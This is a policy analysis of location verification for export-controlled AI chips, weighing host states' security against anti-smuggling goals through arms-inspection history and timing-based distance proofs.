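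### China's suspicion of the H20

China quickly treated location verification as a security threat. In July 2025, its top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and backdoor risks (a backdoor is a hidden way around a product's security) in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Free Malaysia Today links the summons to American calls for location verification and reports that the regulator asked whether Nvidia's products would let the United States bypass their security features.

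In August 2025, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and opposed adding either, saying that hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Software experts cited in the Reuters story say that Nvidia could add location verification without weakening its chips' security.

The suspicion still mattered in December 2025. When President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200 to China, foreign policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it.

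China has asked about backdoors, which would let an outsider do something the owner had not agreed to. But Fleet Intelligence can reveal a cluster while working exactly as Nvidia describes, with the owner's knowledge and no flaw in the chip. A host state with a secret cluster should therefore ask whether the owner should send location data abroad, even if the chips are proven to have no backdoor.

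### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to two people with direct knowledge. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* summarizes the report, in which Reuters could not establish how common the practice was or exactly which agencies took part. Dell said it was unaware of the trackers, AMD and Super Micro declined to comment, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

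According to Reason, the authorities need either a warrant or the company's consent to track a private company's shipment, and with a warrant they do not have to tell the company. These rules limit what the government may do to American companies, but they may give little protection to a foreign ministry that receives the shipment.

A hidden tracker follows a single shipment and probably stops being useful when its battery dies or someone throws away the packaging. Until then, it could reveal the exact building, while a timing check would reveal only the region. The report also makes tampering with deliveries seem more plausible. If an agency can open a shipment of servers to add a tracker, a hostile service with similar access could add something else.

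Supporters of location verification can say that an open, approximate check is better than trackers hidden in shipments. A suspicious buyer can reply that American authorities were willing to track shipments secretly, so it has no particular reason to believe they will stop at the approximate check.

### Does the US bill rule out these uses?

Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist and former tech policy counsel, warned soon after the Chip Security Act appeared that tracking could do "more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that hackers would target any system for locating chips. He also thinks smugglers could fool it or switch it off, so honest companies would bear most of the cost.

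A database of chip locations would be worth stealing however the chips were located, which supports his warning about sensitive locations. Some of his other reasons are weaker. He has in mind chips with radio beacons or GPS, as well as features that contact a server, but the Act requires neither beacons nor GPS. A timing check that uses a secret key is also harder to fool than he suggests.

Some critics compare the proposal with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison. It argues that the Clipper Chip used secret algorithms and gave access to the content of messages, whereas location software would be open to inspection, would run under the chip owner's control and could not read what the chip was processing. This answers the charge that location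 verification is a backdoor, but not Hoefer's point about locations, because the Clipper Chip was not a tool for locating buildings.

The fund also says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The text it quotes is weaker, because it only bars anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A company could still add a kill switch, and another law could still require one. The passage also places no limit on what officials may do with a list of locations, so it would not stop a verifier from delaying a license or asking where 500 chips had gone.

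The fund said location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia's plan already allows more disclosure than that, because Fleet Intelligence records support BIS audits, which can take place without such evidence. Nvidia chose this arrangement and the Act does not require it, but the result is much the same for the ministry renting chips in the warehouse.

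### What foreign buyers stand to gain

Supporters think buyers will accept the checks because the alternatives are worse. The CAIS Action Fund argues that if the US government can't tell where chips go, it must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. AI Frontiers suggests that location verification could make it easier to sell chips to "swing states", countries that keep good relations with both the United States and China.

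Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois seller with a regional hub in Malaysia, broadly agreed in an interview for Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. He worried that the new licensing rules were "vilifying an entire region" and said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork. But he said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help its customers get approval for GPUs.

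Rudometkin represents a business that wants to deliver servers, and his customers would probably accept Nvidia knowing roughly where those servers are. A defense ministry in the same country has more to lose. Gulf governments have particular reason to worry because Iran has already bombed data centers in the region, but they also need American approval to get the chips for their largest AI projects. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told the Senate on 3 December that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the technology. A country that refuses might keep its clusters better hidden, but it could also get fewer American chips.

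## Have arms inspections exposed states to attack before?

States have let foreign inspectors examine their weapons for about a century, and some have regretted it. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed buildings in Iraq that UN inspectors had spent years studying. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, but neither attacked the other. The two cases differ mainly in what else the inspections revealed and how well the inspected state could survive an attack.

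### The tradeoff between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money, mainly because inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance. Someone checking that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

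Their model has two states, one that might arm secretly and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step, such as an attack or an arms buildup. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. Admitting monitors makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring meets two requirements:

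- **Transparency:** the chance of detection must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** the monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 10 points by cheating undetected and lose 30 if its rival caught it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the state has no incentive to cheat when 30*p* ≥ 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 25%. The rival values the agreement at 50 points and an attack without inspections at 40. Inspectors learn things that would help an attacker, so the value of an attack rises by 2 points for every ten percentage points of *p*. The rival would then prefer to attack once *p* passed 50%, so any chance of detection between 25% and 50% would deter both cheating and attack.

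If the inspected buildings also contain other military secrets, every ten-percentage-point increase in *p* might add 5 points instead of 2. The rival would then prefer to attack once *p* passed 20%, which is below the 25% needed to deter cheating. No level of inspection would work, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. They could still reach one if satellites and spies alone gave the rival a 25% chance of detecting cheating, because then neither state would have to admit inspectors.

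Without this tradeoff, even a very strong temptation to cheat would not prevent an agreement in the model, because the state could become transparent enough that its rival would almost certainly catch any cheating.

### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman compare the model with negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War.

| Negotiation | Could rivals check without inspectors? | What inspections might have exposed | Result |
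|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because shipyards took years to build them in the open | No inspections needed | Washington and London naval treaties |
| Armies and aircraft, same period | No, because conscripts and civilian factories could switch quickly to military use | Britain's low stocks and American defenses in the Philippines | No agreement |
| Nuclear freeze, 1964 | Not well enough | Military secrets on both sides | No agreement |
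| SALT I, a few years later | Yes, by satellite | No inspections needed | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, because the launchers were mobile | Missile factories, radar and stealth technology | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under narrower inspections | INF Treaty |

Britain's case shows that a state may want to hide weakness as well as strength. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. British ministers also worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. According to War on the Rocks, President Eisenhower made his Open Skies proposal for mutual surveillance flights when Soviet security depended on hiding the country's weakness. A chip count could similarly embarrass a state by showing that its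 armed forces have very little computing power.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them rather than sampling failed negotiations at random. The arms races they cover account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the stakes were high, but that share doesn't measure how often the tradeoff prevented an agreement. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is hard to overcome mainly because states refuse inspections thorough enough to satisfy each other's hawks. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

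### Iraq's inspectors and the bombing of 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and missile programs. More than 7,000 inspectors served on it over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). The soldiers and spies who concealed Iraq's weapons programs also protected its president, Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who studied how Iraq hid weapons inevitably learned how it guarded him.

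American intelligence took advantage of the UN inspections in Iraq. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that from February 1996 an UNSCOM team in Baghdad used American equipment to listen to the radios and mobile phones of Saddam's security units. Former inspector Scott Ritter said the United States took over the system in April 1998 and shared nothing it learned. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied handing over control. All the inspectors had signed contracts promising not to pass data to their governments, but those contracts could not stop a government from collecting data with equipment it operated itself.

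A second operation reportedly took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras, and that the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation was not meant to find banned weapons. The White House declined to comment directly. Butler, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general said they had not known about it.

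Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. The inspectors left Baghdad in December, and American and British forces almost immediately began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. Its official aims included weakening Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1998*.

The target list suggests a broader aim. Arkin's *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), published in The Washington Post, counts 100 targets. Only 13 were facilities linked to chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Another 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks. The rest were 35 air defense targets and three Republican Guard bases.

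#### Did inspection data guide the bombs?

American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspections and called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

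The most direct evidence about targeting comes from Arkin, who interviewed almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He writes that the folders UNSCOM prepared for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the military's targeting folders. UNSCOM had also put cameras in the suspected missile plants and listed equipment that Iraq could not replace. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), reported at the time that the campaign drew on defectors and on years of study "bolstered by the findings of UN weapons inspectors".

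Lynch was more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether intelligence from the eavesdropping had helped choose the targets. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change the regime. That denial does not rule out its use in choosing targets. In TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), another White House aide said that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

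Inspection findings therefore very probably helped planners choose and describe targets, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and the planners also had other sources. The inspections probably did not cause the attack, since Washington had its own reasons to bomb, but they seem to have made it more precise, especially against the regime. Planners largely left out production sites for chemical and biological weapons because they couldn't identify the sites with enough certainty, so information about Saddam's guards may have been the inspectors' more useful contribution to the bombing, even though the UN had not sent the inspectors to find it.

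#### What the spying cost

Iraq did not let UNSCOM back in. By 2000, the CIA was complaining that it was hard to judge the state of Iraq's weapons programs without access on the ground, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996, and Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors largely to protect himself from a coup or assassination. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff, the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too confident, because Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might have gone to war even with proof that he had disarmed.

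UNSCOM also shows the limits of relying on a neutral inspector. In principle, a third party can see everything and report only whether a state is complying, but UNSCOM depended on intelligence and technicians from a government that wanted to know more than whether Iraq was complying. A UN panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors where possible, instead of experts lent by governments.

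### Why the superpowers could share missile coordinates

The United States signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) with the Soviet Union in 1991 and a successor, New START, with Russia in 2010. Under both treaties, the two sides declared the numbers, types and locations of their long-range nuclear weapons, including the coordinates of missile silos. Each side checked the other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. Baker finds no known major failure in either treaty's verification system.

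Each side learned little from the coordinates, because satellites had been photographing the silos for decades. The coordinates also did not make a disarming attack practical. Each side kept missiles on submarines, and the treaties did not require it to disclose their positions at sea. Russia also had missiles on trucks, which could leave their bases. The silos were hardened, so an attacker would have needed at least one accurate nuclear warhead for each and would still have faced retaliation from the submarines.

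In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger thinks that states with relatively small nuclear forces would find it harder than larger powers would to allow monitoring and stay secure. If a state kept 20 missiles at three bases, a rival that learned where the bases were could destroy most of the missiles.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia still have the coordinates they received while it was in force. That matters little for silos, which satellites can photograph, but a host state that declared a hidden computing cluster would have to move it to make it secret again.

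### Iran's accusation against the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. On 13 June 2025, a few days after IAEA inspectors last verified Iran's enriched uranium, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers.

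Their most specific claim concerns a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said it was the first site struck and that only the IAEA had information about its location, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility*. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported a claim by an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. In November 2026, Eslami was still accusing Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

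Grossi called the accusations "lies". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that the sites and much of what happened inside them were publicly well known. His argument is convincing for the largest sites. Western intelligence agencies knew about the underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Baker notes that national intelligence agencies give the IAEA tips about suspected sites, so attackers may know about a site before the inspectors do.

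Grossi's argument about public knowledge is weaker for the scientists and the fuel plant, which few outsiders had heard of. But no independent evidence has confirmed that the IAEA leaked information about either. The agency did report that the strikes hit two centrifuge production sites it had monitored under the 2015 nuclear deal. That overlap proves little, because inspectors and attackers were both interested in the sites that mattered most to Iran's program.

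However, the agency's files are not perfectly secure. Days before the war, Grossi accused Iran of secretly obtaining and analyzing confidential IAEA documents some years earlier (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). If Iran could get them, a better-equipped intelligence service might have done so too, without any inspector's help.

Iran had kept some sites off limits to inspectors even before the war. Coe and Vaynman noted in 2019 that the 2015 deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Inspectors at those bases could have given the United States useful targeting information. Coe and Vaynman cite political scientist Austin Long's 2015 article "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

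After the strikes, Iran passed a law banning new surveillance cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the IAEA, according to the Stimson Center. State television said the ban would last until Iran had guarantees for the security of its facilities and scientists, DW reported. The ban did not stop the United States and Israel from bombing Iranian nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. By June, the IAEA was calling its lack of access a "proliferation concern", according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. In August, Eslami said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an agreed protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

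Iran is therefore much weaker evidence than Iraq that inspections help an attacker. But it does show that a state can stop cooperating because it suspects a leak, whether or not one occurred. A chip verifier would face the same problem after any attack on a cluster in its records, and would find it very hard to prove that the attacker had used other sources.

### Managed access

Some inspection agreements allow managed access, in which the inspected state lets inspectors in but limits what they can see. The state must then find another way to answer their questions about whatever it hides. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, has similar provisions.

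In negotiating the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related sites, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the later American proposal gave inspectors access to only one production facility. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Americans accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement.

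The Soviet leadership also came to believe that the military's secrecy was hiding waste and incompetence more than anything that affected the balance of power. A host state might ask whether the same is true before it accepts a ministry's claim that a cluster's location must stay secret.

A small random sample can provide strong evidence of compliance. The invented state's warehouse has 4,000 chips, which would fill 500 servers at eight per server. Suppose 50 of the servers are breaking an agreed rule, and inspectors can recognize a violation whenever they examine an affected server. Inspectors who examine 25 servers chosen at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one violation, and the operator can keep the other 475 servers covered.

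But managed access protects only what is inside a building. Inspectors still have to go there, so the covers and the random choice can't hide a secret cluster's location from the rival that sent them. Unless an agreement has special rules for secret clusters, the location may be the most damaging thing the rival learns.

### How computing clusters differ from silos

Baker's comparison between data centers and nuclear sites works better for some clusters than for others.

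| | Missile silo | Large commercial AI campus | Small military cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move? | No | No | Sometimes, if it is in containers |
| Can it withstand an attack? | Yes, except a very close nuclear strike | Poorly, because its cooling and power equipment is exposed | Poorly |
| Can satellites find it? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Does it have civilian users? | No | Mostly | Few or none |
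| Can outsiders tell what it is for? | Yes | Only in part | Rarely |

Like a missile silo, a large data center campus can't move and is already visible to rivals, so declaring its location gives away little. But a campus is far more fragile. Cheap drones can disable one, as the attacks on Amazon's data centers showed, while destroying a silo takes an accurate nuclear warhead. Many more states could therefore make use of a campus's location than a silo's, which helps only a major nuclear power.

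A small military cluster is also fragile, and it may depend on secrecy as a missile submarine does. START required each side to declare its silos but let it hide its submarines at sea. A registry of every AI chip would leave a state with no similar hidden reserve of computing power.

Civilian use makes the problem harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want arms control to restrict the valuable civilian ones. In this respect, AI chips are more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s than missiles. Negotiators never found an acceptable way to check that a factory making airliners would not switch to bombers, and a data center can switch from forecasting weather to selecting targets in an afternoon with no visible change.

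Chips might be easier to count than aircraft. Very few factories make the most advanced ones, and each chip can carry a cryptographic identity, so a verifier might not have to enter every data center. But the count would not show what the chips were being used for. A treaty limiting AI training would therefore need more intrusive checks than a treaty limiting silos, at sites that may contain many other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to fail under those conditions.

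States might avoid part of the difficulty by starting with the least sensitive sites. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, commercial campuses would be a natural place to start, although a state could still cheat at the sites it left out.

Export enforcement only has to show that chips are not in a forbidden country, so it requires little transparency in Coe and Vaynman's terms. An anti-smuggling scheme that collects site-level records, which it doesn't need for that purpose, exposes the host state to unnecessary danger.

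## Could a chip prove which country it is in and nothing more?

A timing check can reveal little beyond a chip's country, provided the site is far from any border and the rules allow slow replies. How much it reveals also depends on whether the verifier asks where the chip is, whether it is in country A, or whether it is outside country B. IAPS considers finding a chip anywhere in the world much harder than checking that it isn't in a restricted country, and thinks the second kind of check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

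American policy mostly calls for checking whether chips are outside certain countries. The White House's AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, called for using location verification to ensure that "the chips are not in countries of concern". The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip to a destination of concern. An exclusion proof would satisfy both. The Act may soon become law. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed it as one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills.

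### One chip in Tokyo, three questions

In an IAPS example, a Japanese company installs a controlled chip in central Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and messages between data centers in the two cities take 4.665 milliseconds one way on average. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so IAPS considers it implausible that the chip is in China.

In a second version, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the bound to 4,848 km, so the verifier can't rule out China. This doesn't prove smuggling, since Tokyo is also within 4,848 km of Osaka, but IAPS thinks it would justify an investigation.

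The reply from Tokyo reveals very little about the site's location. A disc with a radius of 933 km covers about 2.7 million square km, seven times the area of Japan, though much of it is sea. The reply also doesn't prove that the chip is in Japan, because the disc includes South Korea and part of North Korea. IAPS dismisses North Korea because it has so few connections to the global internet, but that reasoning doesn't apply to South Korea, which has excellent connections.

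| Question | What the verifier compares with 933 km | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip outside China? | About 960 km from Osaka to the nearest Chinese territory | Yes, if signals travel no faster than in fiber |
| Is it in Japan? | About 560 km from Osaka to the South Korean mainland | Not proven |
| Where is it? | Nothing | Somewhere in 2.7 million square km |

The 960 km and 560 km figures are map distances that IAPS doesn't give. The 960 km figure shows how narrow the margin is. Shanghai is about 1,370 km from Osaka, but China's nearest territory is far to the north, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, and the bound stops less than 30 km short of it. The bound extends slightly into Russia, whose coast near Nakhodka is about 910 km from Osaka.

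The margin disappears if the verifier allows for signals traveling at the speed of light in a vacuum. The same 4.665 milliseconds then gives a bound of about 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. A straight radio link from Shanghai could deliver a message to Osaka in 4.57 milliseconds, just fast enough to imitate the chip in Tokyo. IAPS doubts that a smuggler could do this, because signals lose time when they switch between fiber and radio or laser. A verifier worried about a government with a large budget might not want to assume the same.

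### Fitting the whole disc inside the border

For an exclusion proof, IAPS's rule is that the nearest restricted place must be farther away than the distance bound. It gives no matching rule for an in-country proof, but one follows from the geometry. The whole disc must lie inside the border, except where it extends over the sea. If *b* is the distance from the landmark to the nearest foreign soil and *v* is the signal speed, the longest round-trip time that still proves the chip is in the country is

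t = 2b / v

In fiber, that allows one millisecond for every 100 km between the landmark and the border. An exclusion proof uses the same formula, but *b* is the distance to the nearest forbidden country, which is often much greater. The limits below use approximate map distances and leave out disputed islands.

| Landmark | Question | Nearest place to rule out | Longest round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
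| São Paulo | Is the chip in Brazil? | Paraguay, 780 km | 7.8 ms |
| Tokyo | Is it outside China? | Northeastern China, 1,080 km | 10.8 ms |
| Gdansk | Is it outside Russia? | Kaliningrad region, 65 km | 0.65 ms |
| Singapore | Is it in Singapore? | Malaysia, 10 km | 0.1 ms |
| Singapore | Is it outside China? | Hainan, 1,970 km | 19.7 ms |

A large country can set a loose time limit. With a limit of 5 milliseconds, any chip that passed a test from a landmark in São Paulo would be within 500 km of it, in a disc of about 785,000 square km, roughly the area of Turkey. Even if signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the disc's radius would be 750 km, still too short to reach Paraguay.

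A chip in Singapore could not prove its country and nothing more. A disc that fits inside Singapore has a radius of at most about 10 km, so the chip would have to reply within 0.1 milliseconds. If signing the reply takes half a millisecond, the verifier would have to know the signing time almost exactly and subtract it. The proof would also reveal a lot about the chip's location, because a 10 km disc covers less than half of the country. Sites in the far west are only a few kilometres from Malaysia and would need a landmark very close by.

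An exclusion proof avoids most of this. A chip in Singapore can take almost 20 milliseconds to reply and still prove that it isn't in China. The limit depends on which countries are forbidden. If the list included Myanmar, whose southern tip is about 1,100 km from Singapore, the limit would fall to about 11 milliseconds, which is still easy to meet. An exclusion proof is therefore much better for a small state with friendly neighbors, but it would not work if the verifier needed to know whether the chip had crossed into Malaysia.

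### Making every site reply in the same time

A generous time limit doesn't hide a site if its chips reply as fast as they can. A chip 5 km from the São Paulo landmark might reply in a fraction of a millisecond, which would show that it is in or near the city. The chip has to delay its reply to reveal only that it is in Brazil.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called flexHEG, which would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can certify what the chip does. According to the paper, the device could, in principle, delay its replies until the measurement "only barely confirms" that it is in the expected region.

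They don't specify how long to wait before replying, but a fixed round-trip time would work. The verifier and the host state agree on a landmark and a round-trip time, such as 5 milliseconds, before any checks begin. The landmark sends a random challenge, and the chip signs it. The site then delays the reply so that it reaches the landmark 5 milliseconds after the challenge was sent. The landmark records a pass if the signature is valid and the reply arrived in time.

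Suppose the invented state is large and has one landmark near its center, more than 500 km from any border. If signals average 150 km per millisecond on real routes, its five sites would reply as follows:

| Site | Distance from landmark | Time without delay | Bound without delay | Added delay | Bound with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger cloud campus | 40 km | 0.53 ms | 53 km | 4.47 ms | 500 km |
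| Research center | 150 km | 2.00 ms | 200 km | 3.00 ms | 500 km |
| Telecoms company | 250 km | 3.33 ms | 333 km | 1.67 ms | 500 km |
| Military warehouse | 300 km | 4.00 ms | 400 km | 1.00 ms | 500 km |
| Smaller cloud campus | 350 km | 4.67 ms | 467 km | 0.33 ms | 500 km |

The delay gives all 100,000 chips the same round-trip time and the same bound, so an analyst can no longer use those times to sort them into five groups. The analyst might still tell the chips apart using the network addresses or the registry, so the delay protects the warehouse only if those records don't reveal it.

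The scheme fixes the total time rather than the delay, because a constant delay would do little to hide a site's location. With several landmarks, each needs its own agreed total, so the site has to work out a separate delay for each, which it can do by pinging the landmark and timing the answer itself.

#### Practical limits

The site has to delay everything it sends to the landmark, including the messages that set up the connection. The protocol in IAPS's later design document has the chip first open an encrypted connection to a landmark. If the site's equipment answered the setup messages immediately, the landmark could time those answers and ignore the delayed reply. The simplest solution is probably a gateway at the edge of the data center that delays all traffic to landmarks and refuses to answer pings from any other server.

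Sites too far from the landmark can't use the scheme. At 150 km per millisecond, a message can travel 375 km and back in 5 milliseconds, so a site 450 km from the landmark would fail even though it is inside the 500 km disc. The host state would need a second landmark. If the military warehouse were the only site using that landmark, every passed check would show that the warehouse was somewhere near it.

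Nearby landmarks are less likely to expose a chip's location if every round trip takes the same total time. For example, a landmark in Tokyo could require replies from all local chips to arrive exactly 7.2 milliseconds after it sends a request. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would have to be within 1,080 km of the landmark, which is just close enough to rule out China. The verifier would get stronger evidence than the Osaka landmark provides, without learning where in the Tokyo region the chip is.

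### Why sites near a border must reveal more

A fixed total works much less well for a site near a border. Suppose a data center is *x* km from the nearest foreign soil. By the triangle inequality, that soil is at most *x* km farther from any landmark than the data center is. To rule out that soil, at least one landmark's upper bound on the chip's distance must therefore exceed the true distance by less than *x* km, no matter how many landmarks are used.

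For a site 30 km from the border, the distance bound can exceed the true distance by at most 30 km, or 0.3 milliseconds of round-trip time. Detours, queues, signing and any delay the operator adds for secrecy must all fit within that time. Detours usually grow with distance, so the landmark has to be close, and a close landmark with a tight limit confines the site to a small disc.

The next table shows the widest disc that could still prove a site is in the country. The fast route carries signals at 153 km per millisecond, the highest speed Cho and colleagues observed between their landmarks. The slow route carries them at about 86 km per millisecond, the speed implied by IAPS's Tokyo example, in which the two cities are about 400 km apart. Both calculations assume the landmark is directly inland from the site and signing takes no time.

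| Distance to the border | Spare round-trip time | Widest disc, fast route | Widest disc, slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 ms | 426 km radius | 175 km radius |
| 30 km | 0.3 ms | 128 km radius | 53 km radius |
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 43 km radius | 18 km radius |

For a site 10 km from the border on a slow route, the widest possible disc covers about 960 square km, roughly 1/800 the area of the 500 km disc available to a site deep inside a large state. Armed forces often put facilities near hostile borders, so some of the sites that most need secrecy would be hidden within the smallest areas.

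For an exclusion proof, only borders with forbidden countries matter. A Polish site near Germany could reply slowly and still prove that it isn't in Russia, while a site near Kaliningrad could not. The agreed limit on reply time can also reveal roughly where a site is. If most of Poland had a limit of 3 milliseconds, a request for a 0.3-millisecond limit at one military cluster would show that it was close to Russia or its ally Belarus. Poland could conceal this better by applying the tighter limit to every data center in a wide border region, including commercial ones.

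*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how accurate timing can be around export-controlled countries as an open research question. IAPS's design document says that the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas need especially dense landmark coverage. That coverage would also locate honest sites there more precisely.

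### Would the delay help smugglers?

The main objection to adding delay is that smugglers do it too. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers used delays to shift a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. AI Frontiers says that an unusually wide range of possible locations could be a warning sign for regulators. If honest sites also delay their replies, that sign becomes much less useful.

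Whether delay helps a smuggler depends on how the verifier uses the result. In one of IAPS's examples, a Russian company has a chip in Kaliningrad but claims it is in Gdansk, about 100 km away. By slowing its replies, the company can widen the disc of possible locations until it includes Gdansk. A verifier that checks only whether the claimed location is possible would accept this, but one that requires the whole disc to be inside Poland would reject it, because slower replies make the disc larger.

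If the time limit is fixed, a chip outside the disc can't pass by delaying its reply. A message from Kaliningrad to Gdansk and back needs at least one millisecond in fiber, so a limit of 0.65 milliseconds excludes a chip in Kaliningrad. A private fiber line would avoid detours and congestion but not reduce the time below that minimum. IAPS estimates that renting one on this route would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. With a limit of 5 milliseconds at the same landmark, the Kaliningrad chip would pass easily.

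The verifier must therefore set the time limit from the map, before it sees any replies. If it allowed extra time whenever a data center said it needed secrecy, a smuggler would say the same. O'Gara and colleagues are similarly strict about slow replies, saying that the regulator could assume a chip is in a restricted location if the measurements can't rule that out. Under a fixed limit, a military site can use all the allowed time without explanation, but a later reply fails, whatever the reason.

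Fixing the total round-trip time deprives the verifier of some useful evidence. A smuggler could move a chip from an approved data center in Malaysia to a warehouse near a port without causing a change in timing that might otherwise reveal the move. The check would catch the chip only when it left the permitted area or stopped replying. A lawful military site wants this information hidden, so its security conflicts with catching smugglers. The sensible compromise may be to fix the total only in countries where smuggling is rare, though a host state with a poor record would probably object.

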